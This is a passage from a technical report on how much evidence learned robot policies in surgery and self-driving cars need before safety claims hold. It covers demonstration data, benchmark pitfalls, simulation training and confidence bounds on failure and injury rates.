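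Nobody had to intervene in the eight procedures, but Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, told Science Friday that the team ran the robot quite slowly so that people could step in. The team compared the robot with only one surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Because the surgeon had to work on the same tissue, the team had altered the robot's instruments so that they did not really clip or cut. The university's press release misleadingly describes a "lifelike patient", when the robot operated on organs removed from pigs.

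Another problem is that SRT-H's planner calls the duct the "left tube", which works only as long as the duct is on the left. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies in generated video, uses the same label in its written success criteria, counting a clip if the applier surrounds the left tube, closes and leaves the clip in place. If the duct and artery have swapped sides, "left tube" refers to the artery. That might be harmless, because the surgeon clips and cuts both tubes anyway. But if the tube on the left is one that must stay intact, such as the common bile duct, the label does nothing to stop the robot from clipping it.

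The bowel tests included a similar error. Three of the 15 runs on pig tissue failed. In one, the robot did not manage the task at all. In the other two, it completed the retraction but grasped two loops of bowel at once. These two failures are more worrying for safety because the robot pulled on tissue the surgeon had not pointed to.

In Wang and colleagues' live suturing trial, which had five rounds of five stitches, π0 completed 92% of stitches, compared with 75% of attempts in the controlled test. The policy had not improved between the two, but the surgeon in the live trial could move the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. In the controlled test, a person held the thread still and gave no help. The 92% therefore measures the joint performance of the surgeon and robot. Two of the five live rounds failed when the gripper went well off target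 on the last stitch, and the surgeon would have had to put down an instrument to correct the robot.

### What more demonstrations improve

Mazza and colleagues found that more demonstrations improved their version of ACT with sub-networks much more than ordinary ACT. With 30 demonstrations, both had a 45% success rate. With 120, ordinary ACT reached only 50%, while theirs reached 85%. The advantage was less certain in altered conditions, where ordinary ACT succeeded in 6 of 20 runs and their version in 13 of 20. Each set of 20 had five runs each with a new section of bowel, dim light, artificial fat in the way and a slightly moved camera, which is too few to tell which change was hardest.

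In the suture-following study, training on more demonstrations mainly removed incoherent behaviour. The diffusion policy made no sensible attempt in 25–30% of runs when trained on 32 or 64 demonstrations, and this problem faded only above about 128. π0 reached 65% success with 64 demonstrations and stayed between 65% and 75% with more. Even with all 160 demonstrations, every policy misjudged depth in 20–35% of runs. Each policy was tested in only 20 runs, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

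*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more demonstrations cannot replace more varied ones. The team trained three policies to pick up a needle from a suture pad, using 500 demonstrations and then 1,000. With the larger set, total successes out of 60 rose from 48 to 50 on the pad but fell from 11 to 5 on pig liver and gallbladder. The team had varied the lighting and the positions of the pad, needle and instrument, but every demonstration took place on artificial material.

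The best kind of policy differed across these studies. π0 did best at following sutures, but it was the weakest of the three policies in SurgVIL. On the bowel task, the related model π0.5 never completed a run and often began pulling before it had a grip. A smaller VLA, SmolVLA, made erratic movements that Mazza and colleagues describe as dangerous to the target anatomy. Differences between the tasks may partly explain these results, since grasping a thread is a single reach, while the bowel task requires the robot to wait for the surgeon at the right moments. The policies in the bowel study also received no joint readings. An assurance argument for one policy cannot rely on another policy's success at a different task, even when the two policies share an architecture.

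### Camera views, backgrounds and depth

Wang and colleagues also tested the effects of removing a camera and changing the background. They trained separate policies for the single-camera tests. For the background test, they used the original policies and removed the blue surgical drape, exposing the table and clutter underneath.

| Policy | Both cameras | Arm camera only | Side camera only | Both cameras, new background |
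|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 45% | 15% | 50% |

When the background changed, ACT's depth errors rose from 25% to 70% of runs, even though the background should not affect where the thread is. ACT had probably been using the drape to judge distance. The diffusion policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of runs. The two VLAs did better, which supports the case for pretraining as a remedy for changes in appearance, but each still lost 25 percentage points after a change that would hardly affect a human assistant.

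Without the side camera, depth errors rose to 40–65% of runs, and without the arm camera, the policies missed sideways in 30–45%. Losing a view matters in keyhole surgery, where the only camera is often an endoscope. SRT-H and SurgVIL used cameras mounted on the instruments, which Mazza and colleagues note are often infeasible in such operations. Their own policy used only a stereo endoscope, and they attribute failed grasps in preliminary tests on living pigs to a lack of depth information.

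These studies don't report depth errors in enough detail for a safety assessment. The suture-following study counts stopping short of the thread and going past it as the same kind of failure. But going past it could push the gripper into tissue, while a gripper that stops short only misses the thread.

One remedy is to give the policy explicit information about where things are, often called a spatial prior. *SurgTransfer* (2026) describes earlier grasping policies that received the target's outline and depth. STAR, an older robot from Krieger's group, used fuller spatial information when it operated on a live pig in 2022. It combined 3D imaging with fluorescent markers on the tissue and followed a predetermined plan. Such information makes a robot's aim easier to check, but a hospital would have to mark the tissue first.

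Chen and colleagues tried a simpler prior. Software located the needle in the first image and gave the policy the needle's position and direction in that image. This raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on the suture pad, 11 on pig tissue and 13 on chicken breast with fake blood. The prior was two-dimensional, so the policy still had to work out depth. The software did not update the prior during the run, so it would be wrong if the needle slipped or the tissue moved.

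### Getting actions from ordinary surgical video

Surgical videos far outnumber demonstrations with recorded movements, because regulations and robot manufacturers restrict access to the robots' motion data. Video could supply the variety that laboratory recordings lack, if engineers can work out from it how the instruments moved.

Chen and colleagues infer the instrument's movements by matching a 3D model of it to each video frame. Their software adjusts the model's position until its rendered image and outline agree with the video, with a penalty for abrupt changes in acceleration. A calibration step then corrects the estimated depth. The change in position between frames becomes the action label. Training pairs each batch of laboratory demonstrations with an equally large batch of video clips, but errors on the clips count half as much because their labels are less reliable. Ordinary videos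 have no wrist-camera view, so the policy receives a placeholder. The team also hides the wrist image in a quarter of the laboratory examples so that the policy doesn't rely on it too heavily.

The test task was cutting a clipped duct or artery. The table shows successes out of 20, first for policies trained on 700 demonstrations in an artificial gallbladder and then for policies also trained on 700 video clips. GR00T-H is a VLA previously trained on surgical robots.

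| Policy | Training data | Artificial gallbladder | Ordinary pig tissue | Unusual pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Demonstrations only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | With video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | Demonstrations only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | With video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | Demonstrations only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | With video | 14 | 11 | 10 |

In the unusual tissue, the duct and artery had swapped places or the operator had not fully exposed them. Video helped even there, but half of the runs by the two better policies still failed. Policies without video often misjudged depth or approached the wrong tube. These errors were less frequent with video, although the team gives no counts. The team also counted a run as a failure if it took longer than 40 seconds or if a person stopped it because it looked likely to damage tissue, and the totals do not separate these two kinds of failure.

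The improvement is probably larger than ordinary video would have given. The clips for this task came from *ImitateCholec*, Hansen and colleagues' laboratory recordings, which looked much like the ordinary pig tissue in the test. The needle task is a better guide to the effect of ordinary video, because its clips came mainly from two public surgical video datasets. On that task, adding video raised ACT's successes from 1 to 10 out of 20 on pig tissue but only from 1 to 4 on chicken breast with fake blood.

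To check whether the inferred actions mattered, Chen and colleagues trained some policies on the same needle videos with every action label set to zero. Success on the two kinds of animal tissue rose by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for the inferred labels. The test may understate what the images alone contribute, because labels of zero train the policy to stay still in response to images of real tissue.

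Cosmos-H-Surgical generates new video to train the policy. He et al. started with a large video model and trained it on 2,447 surgical clips with written descriptions, then on 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of a needle task on a rubber pad. Given a starting image, the model generates a video of the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates the robot's movements between two frames 16 steps apart. The team trained it on the same few demonstrations and 66 recordings of the robot doing other things, then used it to label either 56 or 560 generated videos with movements. The policy trained on these videos first and then on the real demonstrations.

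The reported success rate of 73.2% is the share of generated videos in which surgical experts judged the task complete, not the policy's success rate. The videos came from the model adapted with five demonstrations. The team tested the policy only in open loop, on 40 held-out recordings. Training on the generated videos reduced the policy's error, but nobody measured how often it would pick up the needle. The team also does not describe removing unsuccessful videos before training, so some of the policy's training examples may have shown failures.

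### What errors in inferred actions mean for assurance

Chen and colleagues measured average position errors of 6.3 mm for the needle driver and 9.5 mm for the scissors, which is more than the width of many of the structures a surgeon would cut. The policies can still work because their labels are differences between positions. Suppose the software estimates an instrument's depth as $\hat z_t=\alpha z_t+b+n_t$, where $z_t$ is the true depth, $\alpha$ is an error of scale, $b$ is a constant offset and $n_t$ is an error that changes from frame to frame. The label is then

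$$\hat z_{t+1}-\hat z_t=\alpha\,(z_{t+1}-z_t)+(n_{t+1}-n_t)$$

The offset cancels, as it does with SRT's relative movements, but the other errors remain. At 30 frames a second, an instrument moving at 15 mm per second travels only 0.5 mm between frames, so even a small flicker in the estimate can exceed the real movement. The average position error does not show how large this flicker is. Training on many examples tends to average out the flicker, but not an error of scale. If the labels exaggerate depth movements by 10%, a policy that copies them exactly will end a 10 mm approach 1 mm too deep, unless it receives a new image in time to correct itself.

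Held-out video won't expose such an error if the same software labels it, because the test labels will be wrong in the same way. Engineers need to compare the labels with directly measured movements for each instrument in the operating domain. In SurgVIL, the error was larger for the scissors, possibly because the team had to build its own 3D model of them.

Generated video adds the risk that the tissue behaves unrealistically. If the generated bowel stretches more easily than real bowel, the policy can learn to pull too far even when the inverse dynamics model labels the instrument's movement perfectly. *SurgΣ* (2026) reports that mixing generated and real demonstrations works best, because the real ones keep the policy consistent with the robot's true dynamics. That helps only in the situations the real demonstrations cover, while generated video is appealing because it can cover others.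 Methods like *SurgTransfer* learn an abstract code for the action instead of explicit movements. The code has no units, so engineers cannot state its error in millimetres until another network converts it into movements.

### Conditions the tests covered and left out

The tests covered changes in appearance best. Neuroscience News reports that SRT-H still worked after the team changed the robot's starting position and added a blood-like dye. Other teams tried dim light, artificial fat, fake blood and new camera angles, with mixed results. But dye only changes the colour of the scene, and none of these tests included active bleeding.

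None of the counted trials included breathing. The bowel in the model abdomen moved when the surgeon or robot pulled it, but not by itself. Suppose tissue moves through 10 mm in a regular four-second breathing cycle, and the robot carries out 20 steps, at 30 steps a second, before it takes in new images. The tissue can move 5 mm in that time, enough to make the robot miss a duct a few millimetres wide.

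Only SurgVIL directly tested unusual anatomy, and its policies that used video succeeded in 24 of 60 runs. Chen and colleagues do not report how many gallbladders those runs involved. The organs used for SRT-H varied naturally, but *ImitateCholec* left out those with abnormal anatomy. None of the success criteria in these studies limited force.

Only Mazza and colleagues tested their policy on living animals, running their bowel policy during surgery on pigs. They show two successful runs and describe failed grasps, but give no success rate. None of these policies has been used on a human patient.

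## Learned driving: where demonstrations are scarce and what tests show

Driving developers have far more recordings than surgical teams do. KE:SAI reports that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model for driving, on 80,000 curated hours, probably selected from more than a million. The curated set is about 4,000 times as long as the *ImitateCholec* gallbladder recordings.

Simple driving needs far less data. An early Wayve model could drive around the block after learning from fewer than 40 hours of recordings from the Cambridge area, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The extra hours matter for rare events and for places unlike those a developer already knows.

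### Rare events in a large dataset

Suppose a lorry sheds its load just ahead of a car once in every 100,000 hours of driving. A random sample of 80,000 hours would have a 45% chance ($e^{-0.8}$) of containing no such event. A million hours would contain about ten, so selecting recordings from a much larger pool helps. But ten demonstrations are still few, and some of the drivers may have reacted badly.

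Policies can also learn responses to rare events that are too specific. KE:SAI's *Talks* describes Fail2Drive, a test in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns. Its 100 paired routes contain 30 objects and 70 scenarios that were new to the policies. Three leading policies did much worse on these. They had memorised how to get around particular obstacles but did not respond to unfamiliar ones.

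Developers try to fill such gaps. For *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, the team looked for situations that its data covered poorly or its policy handled badly, and added 1,400 clips of them. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates artificial video of rare events and uses it to train NVIDIA's model further. World Engine reconstructs dangerous recorded scenes and trains the policy in them. KE:SAI reports that this cut collisions by 45%, and that the same improvement would otherwise have taken 14 times more pretraining data.

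### From camera images to a planned path

An end-to-end driving policy turns camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds, and a conventional controller follows that path. Traditional systems divide this work among separate programs that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path around them.

KE:SAI's recipe from November 2026 shows what such a policy needs. The network has 68 million parameters, not many more than the surgical policy ACT. It receives the front camera's current image and the one from one second earlier, because a single image does not show how other vehicles are moving. It also receives the car's speed and, optionally, three target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the intended route. Without target points, the recordings are ambiguous at a fork because some drivers go left and others right, so KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner, which can choose one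 road.

Target points resolve the ambiguity, but they create the bias mentioned earlier, in which a policy steers toward the points instead of using its view of the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) found that this shortcut also helps policies recover from steering errors. When the car drifts, the policy steers it back toward a point in the middle of the lane, so the shortcut can raise the policy's test score and be mistaken for driving skill.

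The danger appears when a point is wrong, perhaps because roadworks have moved the lane since someone drew the map. Suppose the nearest point is 40 m ahead and 4 m too far to the right. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If it heads straight for the point, it crosses the lane marking after 8 m, or about 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h.

KE:SAI found that withholding the target points until the last stage of training worked better than supplying them from the start, with the same amount of computing. *LEAD* (2025) changes the demonstrations instead. Its expert is a program in CARLA with access to the position of every object, so it can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A policy trained to copy it then gets examples of braking with no visible cause. *LEAD* limited the expert to hazards that were also visible to the policy and supplied denser target points, which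 more than doubled the previous best results on two of CARLA's long-distance tests. Surgical demonstrations could have the same mismatch, since a surgeon who has studied a patient's scan may avoid a vessel that the endoscope does not show.

### Adapting to a new country or vehicle

Engineers usually adapt a policy by adding local recordings to the existing data and continuing training. Wayve has published the most figures on how much local data this takes. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK reveals latest testing result of AI model* and Glassdoor's *Wayve Company Updates* give the American results, Autonomous Vehicle International covers Germany and the new vehicle, and EVMagz covers Japan. Wayve ran all the tests itself.

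| Change | Local or vehicle-specific data | Result Wayve reported |
|---|---|---|
| UK to US | 500 hours, collected over 8 weeks | Close to its UK performance |
| Germany, first tests | None | 3 times its performance in its first US tests |
| Japan, first month | 1% of the data | 2 times its earlier performance |
| New vehicle | 100 hours | 8 times its earlier performance |

These results suggest that adaptation can be quick, but they provide little evidence about safety. A threefold improvement could mean that a safety driver intervenes every 30 km instead of every 10, or every 3,000 km instead of every 1,000. The amounts of data are also small only by the standards of driving. The American figure of 500 hours is 25 times the length of *ImitateCholec*, and 1% of a dataset as large as Alpamayo's would be 800 hours.

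Local data may not explain all of the gain in Japan either. Within three months, Wayve had a model whose training data was 2% Japanese, and it reported improvements of 275% in Japan, 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in the UK. Since performance also rose sharply in the other three countries, a large part of the Japanese improvement probably came from changes that helped everywhere. This fits Wayve's finding that training on British, American and German data together helped more in each region than training on local data alone.

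Wayve's drives in more than 500 cities are harder to interpret. According to the statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the training data came from more than 70 countries, so a city could be missing from the data even though its types of road signs, lane markings and priority rules were covered. Driving in a country with no recordings would be a harder test.

Other companies and researchers are more cautious. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) quotes Nissan's technology chief, who plans to put Wayve's system in a van but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions." Waymo, a competitor, also uses end-to-end learning but says it still needs maps and hand-written rules to ensure safety. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to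 be faster to deploy but would not call either approach safer.

### What driving benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons of driving policies use simulation. Measuring how far a planned path lies from the one the human driver took can favour dangerous plans. In an example from KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), the recorded car drives at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in lane but slows to 70 km/h is 18.75 m from the recording on average, while a plan that swerves 1.8 m to the right and leaves the road is only 0.9 m away.

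*NAVSIM* instead simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores the outcome. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the policy cannot change its plan. The score for each scene is

$$\text{score}=\text{no collision}\times\text{on road}\times\frac{5\,\text{progress}+5\,\text{time margin}+2\,\text{comfort}}{12}$$

where each term lies between 0 and 1, and the time margin reflects how close the car comes to a collision. Leaving the road sets the whole score to zero. A second version adds artificial camera views from shifted positions, to test whether the policy can recover after drifting.

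NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, runs full closed-loop tests. It moves the car according to the policy's output, generates camera images from the new position and repeats the cycle. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab use it for a competition with thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. Each policy must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and has a target of ten plans a second. These requirements exclude some methods that would be too slow for a real car.

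KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter policy did better in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 after less than a day of training on one computer with eight graphics processors. It learned from about 1,800 hours of data, one forty-fourth of the amount used for Alpamayo 1. With the same weights, it also performed about as well on each of six benchmarks as the best policy that only imitates human driving, without practice in a simulator or tuning for one benchmark.

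The result does not show that 1,800 hours are enough for a new place. About 1,650 of those hours came from the Physical AI AV dataset, which also supplies one of AlpaSim's two test tracks. The test scenes were new, but the vehicle and cameras were probably of the same kind as in training. KE:SAI has published a log of more than 50 experiments, including the ones that failed. The log helps outsiders judge the scores, because some of the advantage of the best of 50 variants will be due to luck.

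### Learning by trial and error

A policy can also learn to drive through reinforcement learning, without copying anyone. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. *DriveZero* (2026), by Xiaomi EV's driving team, describes such a system.

The team first trained a "teacher", DriveRL, which receives the exact positions of nearby road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. It controls how quickly the car changes its acceleration and its steering angle. Unless a serious event occurs, its reward at each step is

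$$\text{reward}=\text{goal bonus}+\frac{q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5\,q_6}{H}$$

The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, good comfort cannot make up for a safety score of zero. A run lasts $H$ steps. The teacher earns the goal bonus once, when it reaches its goal. A serious event ends the run and brings a penalty instead.

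The simulator ran 196,608 scenes at once, each lasting 22 seconds. Over 2,400 rounds of training, this added up to about 2.9 million hours of driving and took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Unlike human recordings, the simulated driving contained plenty of mistakes, so the teacher could learn how to recover from them.

A real car does not have the exact position of everything around it, so the team then trained DriveZero, which receives only camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command. This last stage is still imitation learning, but with the teacher program as the expert. The team worked out what the teacher would do in about 100,000 recorded scenes and trained DriveZero to copy it. The final version also learned from 237,000 simulated scenes.

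The table gives the results from *DriveZero*, all on scales from 0 to 100. The nuPlan row gives the teacher's scores, and the other rows give those of the final camera-only policy.

| Benchmark | Form of the test | Recorded human | Best rival trained on human driving | Xiaomi's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes | Closed loop for 15 seconds, exact positions | 86.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
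| NAVSIM, first version | One four-second plan, cameras | 94.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| NAVSIM, second version | As above, plus shifted views | – | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| HUGSIM | Closed loop in reconstructed scenes, cameras | – | 38.1 | 46.6 |

The teacher beats the best imitation-based learned policy by about 5 points on nuPlan's ordinary scenes and by more than 12 on its hard ones. Xiaomi's team gained another half point on average by having the teacher simulate up to 64 alternative actions for one second before choosing one.

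DriveZero outscored the human driver on NAVSIM, but this result is weaker evidence about safety. The human scored 100% for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost points almost entirely for slow progress. DriveZero made faster progress but scored 99.2% for avoiding collisions, or roughly one crash in every 125 four-second scenes, and 99.4% for staying on the road. The comparison is unfair to DriveZero because the recorded traffic had adjusted to the human driver and could not brake for anyone else. Even so, a policy can beat a person on this score while colliding more often.

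HUGSIM better shows what happens when errors compound. DriveZero had never trained on HUGSIM's scenes, which come from four other driving datasets. DriveZero scored 81.9 on easy scenes, 24.7 on hard ones and 27.6 on extreme ones, and on average it completed 54.5% of the route. This was the best result among the policies compared, but it is far below what would be acceptable on a road.

### Does simulation remove the scarcity?

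Training a planner may no longer require recordings of human driving. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained agents entirely on CARLA's maps by having them drive among copies of themselves. The agents came close to the best planning results on benchmarks they had not trained for, and matched the results of DriveZero's teacher. *TerraZero* (2026) also reports leading results from this kind of self-play.

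Small differences between these systems' scores mean little, though. On the reactive nuPlan test, *TerraZero* reports a score of 90.60 for an earlier planner, CaRL, while *DriveZero* reports 93.12 for the same planner. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between the leading systems.

All these planners receive exact positions, and other cars in the test often behave like those in training. In nuPlan's reactive test, the other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and DriveRL trained among cars that followed an approximation of that rule. Xiaomi's team found that self-play made little difference on nuPlan. They still used it to prepare the teacher for real roads, writing that rule-based and replayed traffic does not respond as real drivers do. A good nuPlan score therefore does not show that the policy can handle human drivers who react differently from the simulated cars.

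Other parts of the simulation are simpler still. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so they never step back when the car comes too close. The car follows a model in which tyres don't slip, so the teacher cannot learn to recover from a skid. Running either simulation for longer would not add pedestrians who react or cars that skid.

Training on camera images brings back the need for recordings, because every example needs a matching image. When Xiaomi's team trained DriveZero to copy the teacher in the recorded scenes, it scored 93.6 on NAVSIM, slightly below the 93.9 of a version that copied the human drivers. It overtook that version, with 94.4, only when the team added examples of how the teacher would drive to other destinations from the same starting points. The gain came from more varied examples, as we would expect from the invented hospital example. Adding the simulated scenes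 raised DriveZero's HUGSIM score from 39.4 to 46.6, but its score on extreme scenes fell slightly, from 28.7 to 27.6.

Trial and error therefore helps most with recoveries that nobody recorded, and less with circumstances missing from the simulator. Developers also have to show that the circumstances they simulate are realistic. Some developers keep human driving as a guide. *RAD* (2025) trains a policy by trial and error in photorealistic reconstructions, but adds an imitation term so that it keeps driving much as people do.

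Xiaomi has also tested its teacher policy on a small fleet of real cars, including on a crowded city road, but *DriveZero* gives no failure rate for these drives. The policy had trained on the company's own recordings and relied on separate software to detect objects and map the road, so the drives did not test the camera-only policy that beat the human score on NAVSIM.

### How driving differs from surgery

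Surgery could not match driving's data volume even if every hospital took part. At five minutes per operation, recording 80,000 hours of clipping and cutting would take 960,000 gallbladder removals, more than the roughly 750,000 that American surgeons perform in a year. Cars produce recordings whenever people drive them, so a developer who finds a gap in the data can search a fleet's recordings for more examples, while a surgical team has to wait for the next patient with the unusual anatomy.

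Driving tests are also easier to repeat than surgical ones. Engineers can reconstruct a junction and run a policy through it a thousand times from the same starting position. A surgeon can clip a patient's artery only once, and soft tissue is harder to reconstruct than a street because it deforms when the robot touches it.

Surgery has one safety advantage over driving because the surgeon can inspect a patient's anatomy before the robot starts and, if it looks unusual, do the step by hand. A car enters a new setting every few seconds, so nobody can approve each junction in advance.

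Surgical and driving robots can both cause harm quickly. At 50 km/h, a car that plans ten times a second travels 1.4 m between plans. A surgical instrument moving at 15 mm per second is about 900 times slower, but if it carries out 20 steps before taking in a new image, it travels 10 mm, which is more than the width of a bile duct. Surgical teams can slow the robot down, as SRT-H's developers did, but a car driving very slowly on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

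Stopping is usually safer for a surgical robot than for a car. A surgical robot that holds still in open space does no harm, and a surgeon is there to take over, though stopping can be harmful in some cases, such as when a vessel is bleeding or the instrument is pulling on tissue. A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a level crossing can cause an accident. It may first have to reach the hard shoulder, which means driving competently in the same unfamiliar conditions that made stopping necessary.

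## How many trials a safety claim needs

SRT-H's eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of around 30% because a policy that fails that often would still have about a 6% chance of producing them. Engineers can use the same kind of calculation to work out how many trials they need before claiming that a policy rarely causes harm.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the next. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The value of $p$ at which it reaches 5% is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

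$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. If the true rate were higher than this, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. For large $n$, the limit is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eight trials without failure give a limit of 31%, and 60 give 4.9%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robot studies use roughly 20 to 40 real trials. With no failures, such a study can rule out only failure rates above 14% (for 20 trials) or 7% (for 40).

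A failure doesn't make a test worthless, but it raises the number of trials needed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a procedure for testing a policy whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. They calculated how many trials it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time:

| Failures observed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
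| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

With 100 failures in 2,275 trials, the observed rate is 4.4%. It takes that much evidence to distinguish 4.4% from 5%.

All these limits apply to one fixed policy. If engineers retrain it after the 40th trial, the count, strictly speaking, starts again at zero. The limits also apply only to the kinds of setting used in the trials. If SRT-H's developers excluded organs with crossed arteries from the eight test organs, as they did from the training organs, even the 31% limit does not apply to patients with that anatomy.

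### Seventeen steps on eight organs

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot completed all 17 steps on every organ, for a total of 136 steps without a final failure. Putting $n=136$ into the formula gives a limit of 2.2%, which looks far better than 31%.

Part of the difference arises only because one figure is per step and the other is per procedure. If every step had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a 17-step procedure would be $1-0.978^{17}$, or about 31% again. The 31% figure is the relevant one because a patient undergoes the whole procedure.

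The 2.2% limit is also wrong for single steps, because steps on the same organ are not independent. Suppose the robot cannot handle the anatomy of 30% of gallbladders and fails at every step on them. Its failure rate per step is then 30%, but it would still have a 6% chance of completing all 136 steps, because that only requires all eight gallbladders in the test to be ones it can handle. Testing more steps on the same eight gallbladders would not change that chance.

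Statisticians often approximate the effect of such clustering with an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of organs, $m$ is the number of steps on each, and $\rho$ measures how strongly outcomes on the same organ are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 8 organs and 17 steps, a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives about 52 effective trials and a limit of 5.6% per step. A $\rho$ of 0.5 gives 15 effective trials and a limit of 18%. Estimating $\rho$ from the test would require some failures, and all 136 steps succeeded, so the cautious choice is to count each organ as one trial.

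The steps also differ in difficulty. In Hansen and colleagues' protocol, one step grasps the gallbladder, six place clips, two cut, and the other eight only return the instrument to its starting position. Nearly half of the 136 successes therefore came from movements that carry little risk of clipping the wrong structure.

The same problem arises with new cities in driving. Wayve had no earlier data for about 13 of its 90 cities (14%). Even if the policy had driven in all 13 without a hazardous failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of new cities where it would fail hazardously would be 21%, no matter how many miles it drove in each. That limit assumes the 13 were a random sample.

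### The injury rates that matter in surgery

Bile duct injury is the obvious safety measure for a robot that clips the cystic duct. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 737,908 patients aged 66 or over in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They counted only injuries that needed surgical reconstruction within a year. In the subset they used for comparison, such injuries occurred in 0.23% of patients after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after surgery with a surgeon-controlled robot.

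The injury rate for robotic operations is disputed. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites series of 4,000 to 5,000 robotic operations, many by experienced surgeons, with major injuries in 0.0–0.1% of cases. Rates also depend on which injuries are counted. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, another review, gives 0.1% for major injuries in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies, but 0.4% and 0.8% when it includes minor injuries.

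The next table shows how many operations without an injury a robot would need before its 95% limit fell to each of these rates.

| Reference rate | Rate | Operations without injury |
|---|---|---|
| Major injury, planned keyhole surgery (*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*) | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Injury needing reconstruction, keyhole surgery (Mullens and colleagues) | 0.23% | about 1,300 |
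| Major injury, emergency keyhole surgery (*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*) | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| Injury needing reconstruction, surgeon-controlled robot (Mullens and colleagues) | 0.72% | about 415 |

A developer could cut the required test by a factor of seven by choosing the most lenient comparison. The patients in the comparison must also be at similar risk to those the robot treats. In the keyhole group of Mullens and colleagues, the injury rate was 0.15% for the third of patients at lowest risk and 0.33% for the third at highest risk. A robot tested only on low-risk patients should have to beat the 0.15% rate, and showing that it does takes about 2,000 operations.

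Even these rates are too lenient a standard for a robot that only clips and cuts, because they cover injuries from the whole operation. People had already dissected the tissue and exposed both tubes before SRT-H began, and surgeons can injure the bile duct during that dissection.

A good policy can also fail a test of this size. If its true injury rate is 0.1%, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. Even at 0.03%, a tenth of the 0.3% limit, it fails about a quarter of the time. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a team has to plan a larger test that allows for some injuries. These tests can't use organs from a butcher's supplier, because injuries that appear months later can only be observed in living patients.

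### Road deaths and Waymo's mileage

Human drivers are a harder target to match because deaths per mile are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's death rate is no higher takes $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

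Safety claims about less serious outcomes need far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles. Most of what is known about the safety of driverless cars therefore concerns injuries.

Waymo has the largest record of driving with nobody behind the wheel. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, studied 56.7 million of these miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company's total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025 and may well have passed 275 million since.

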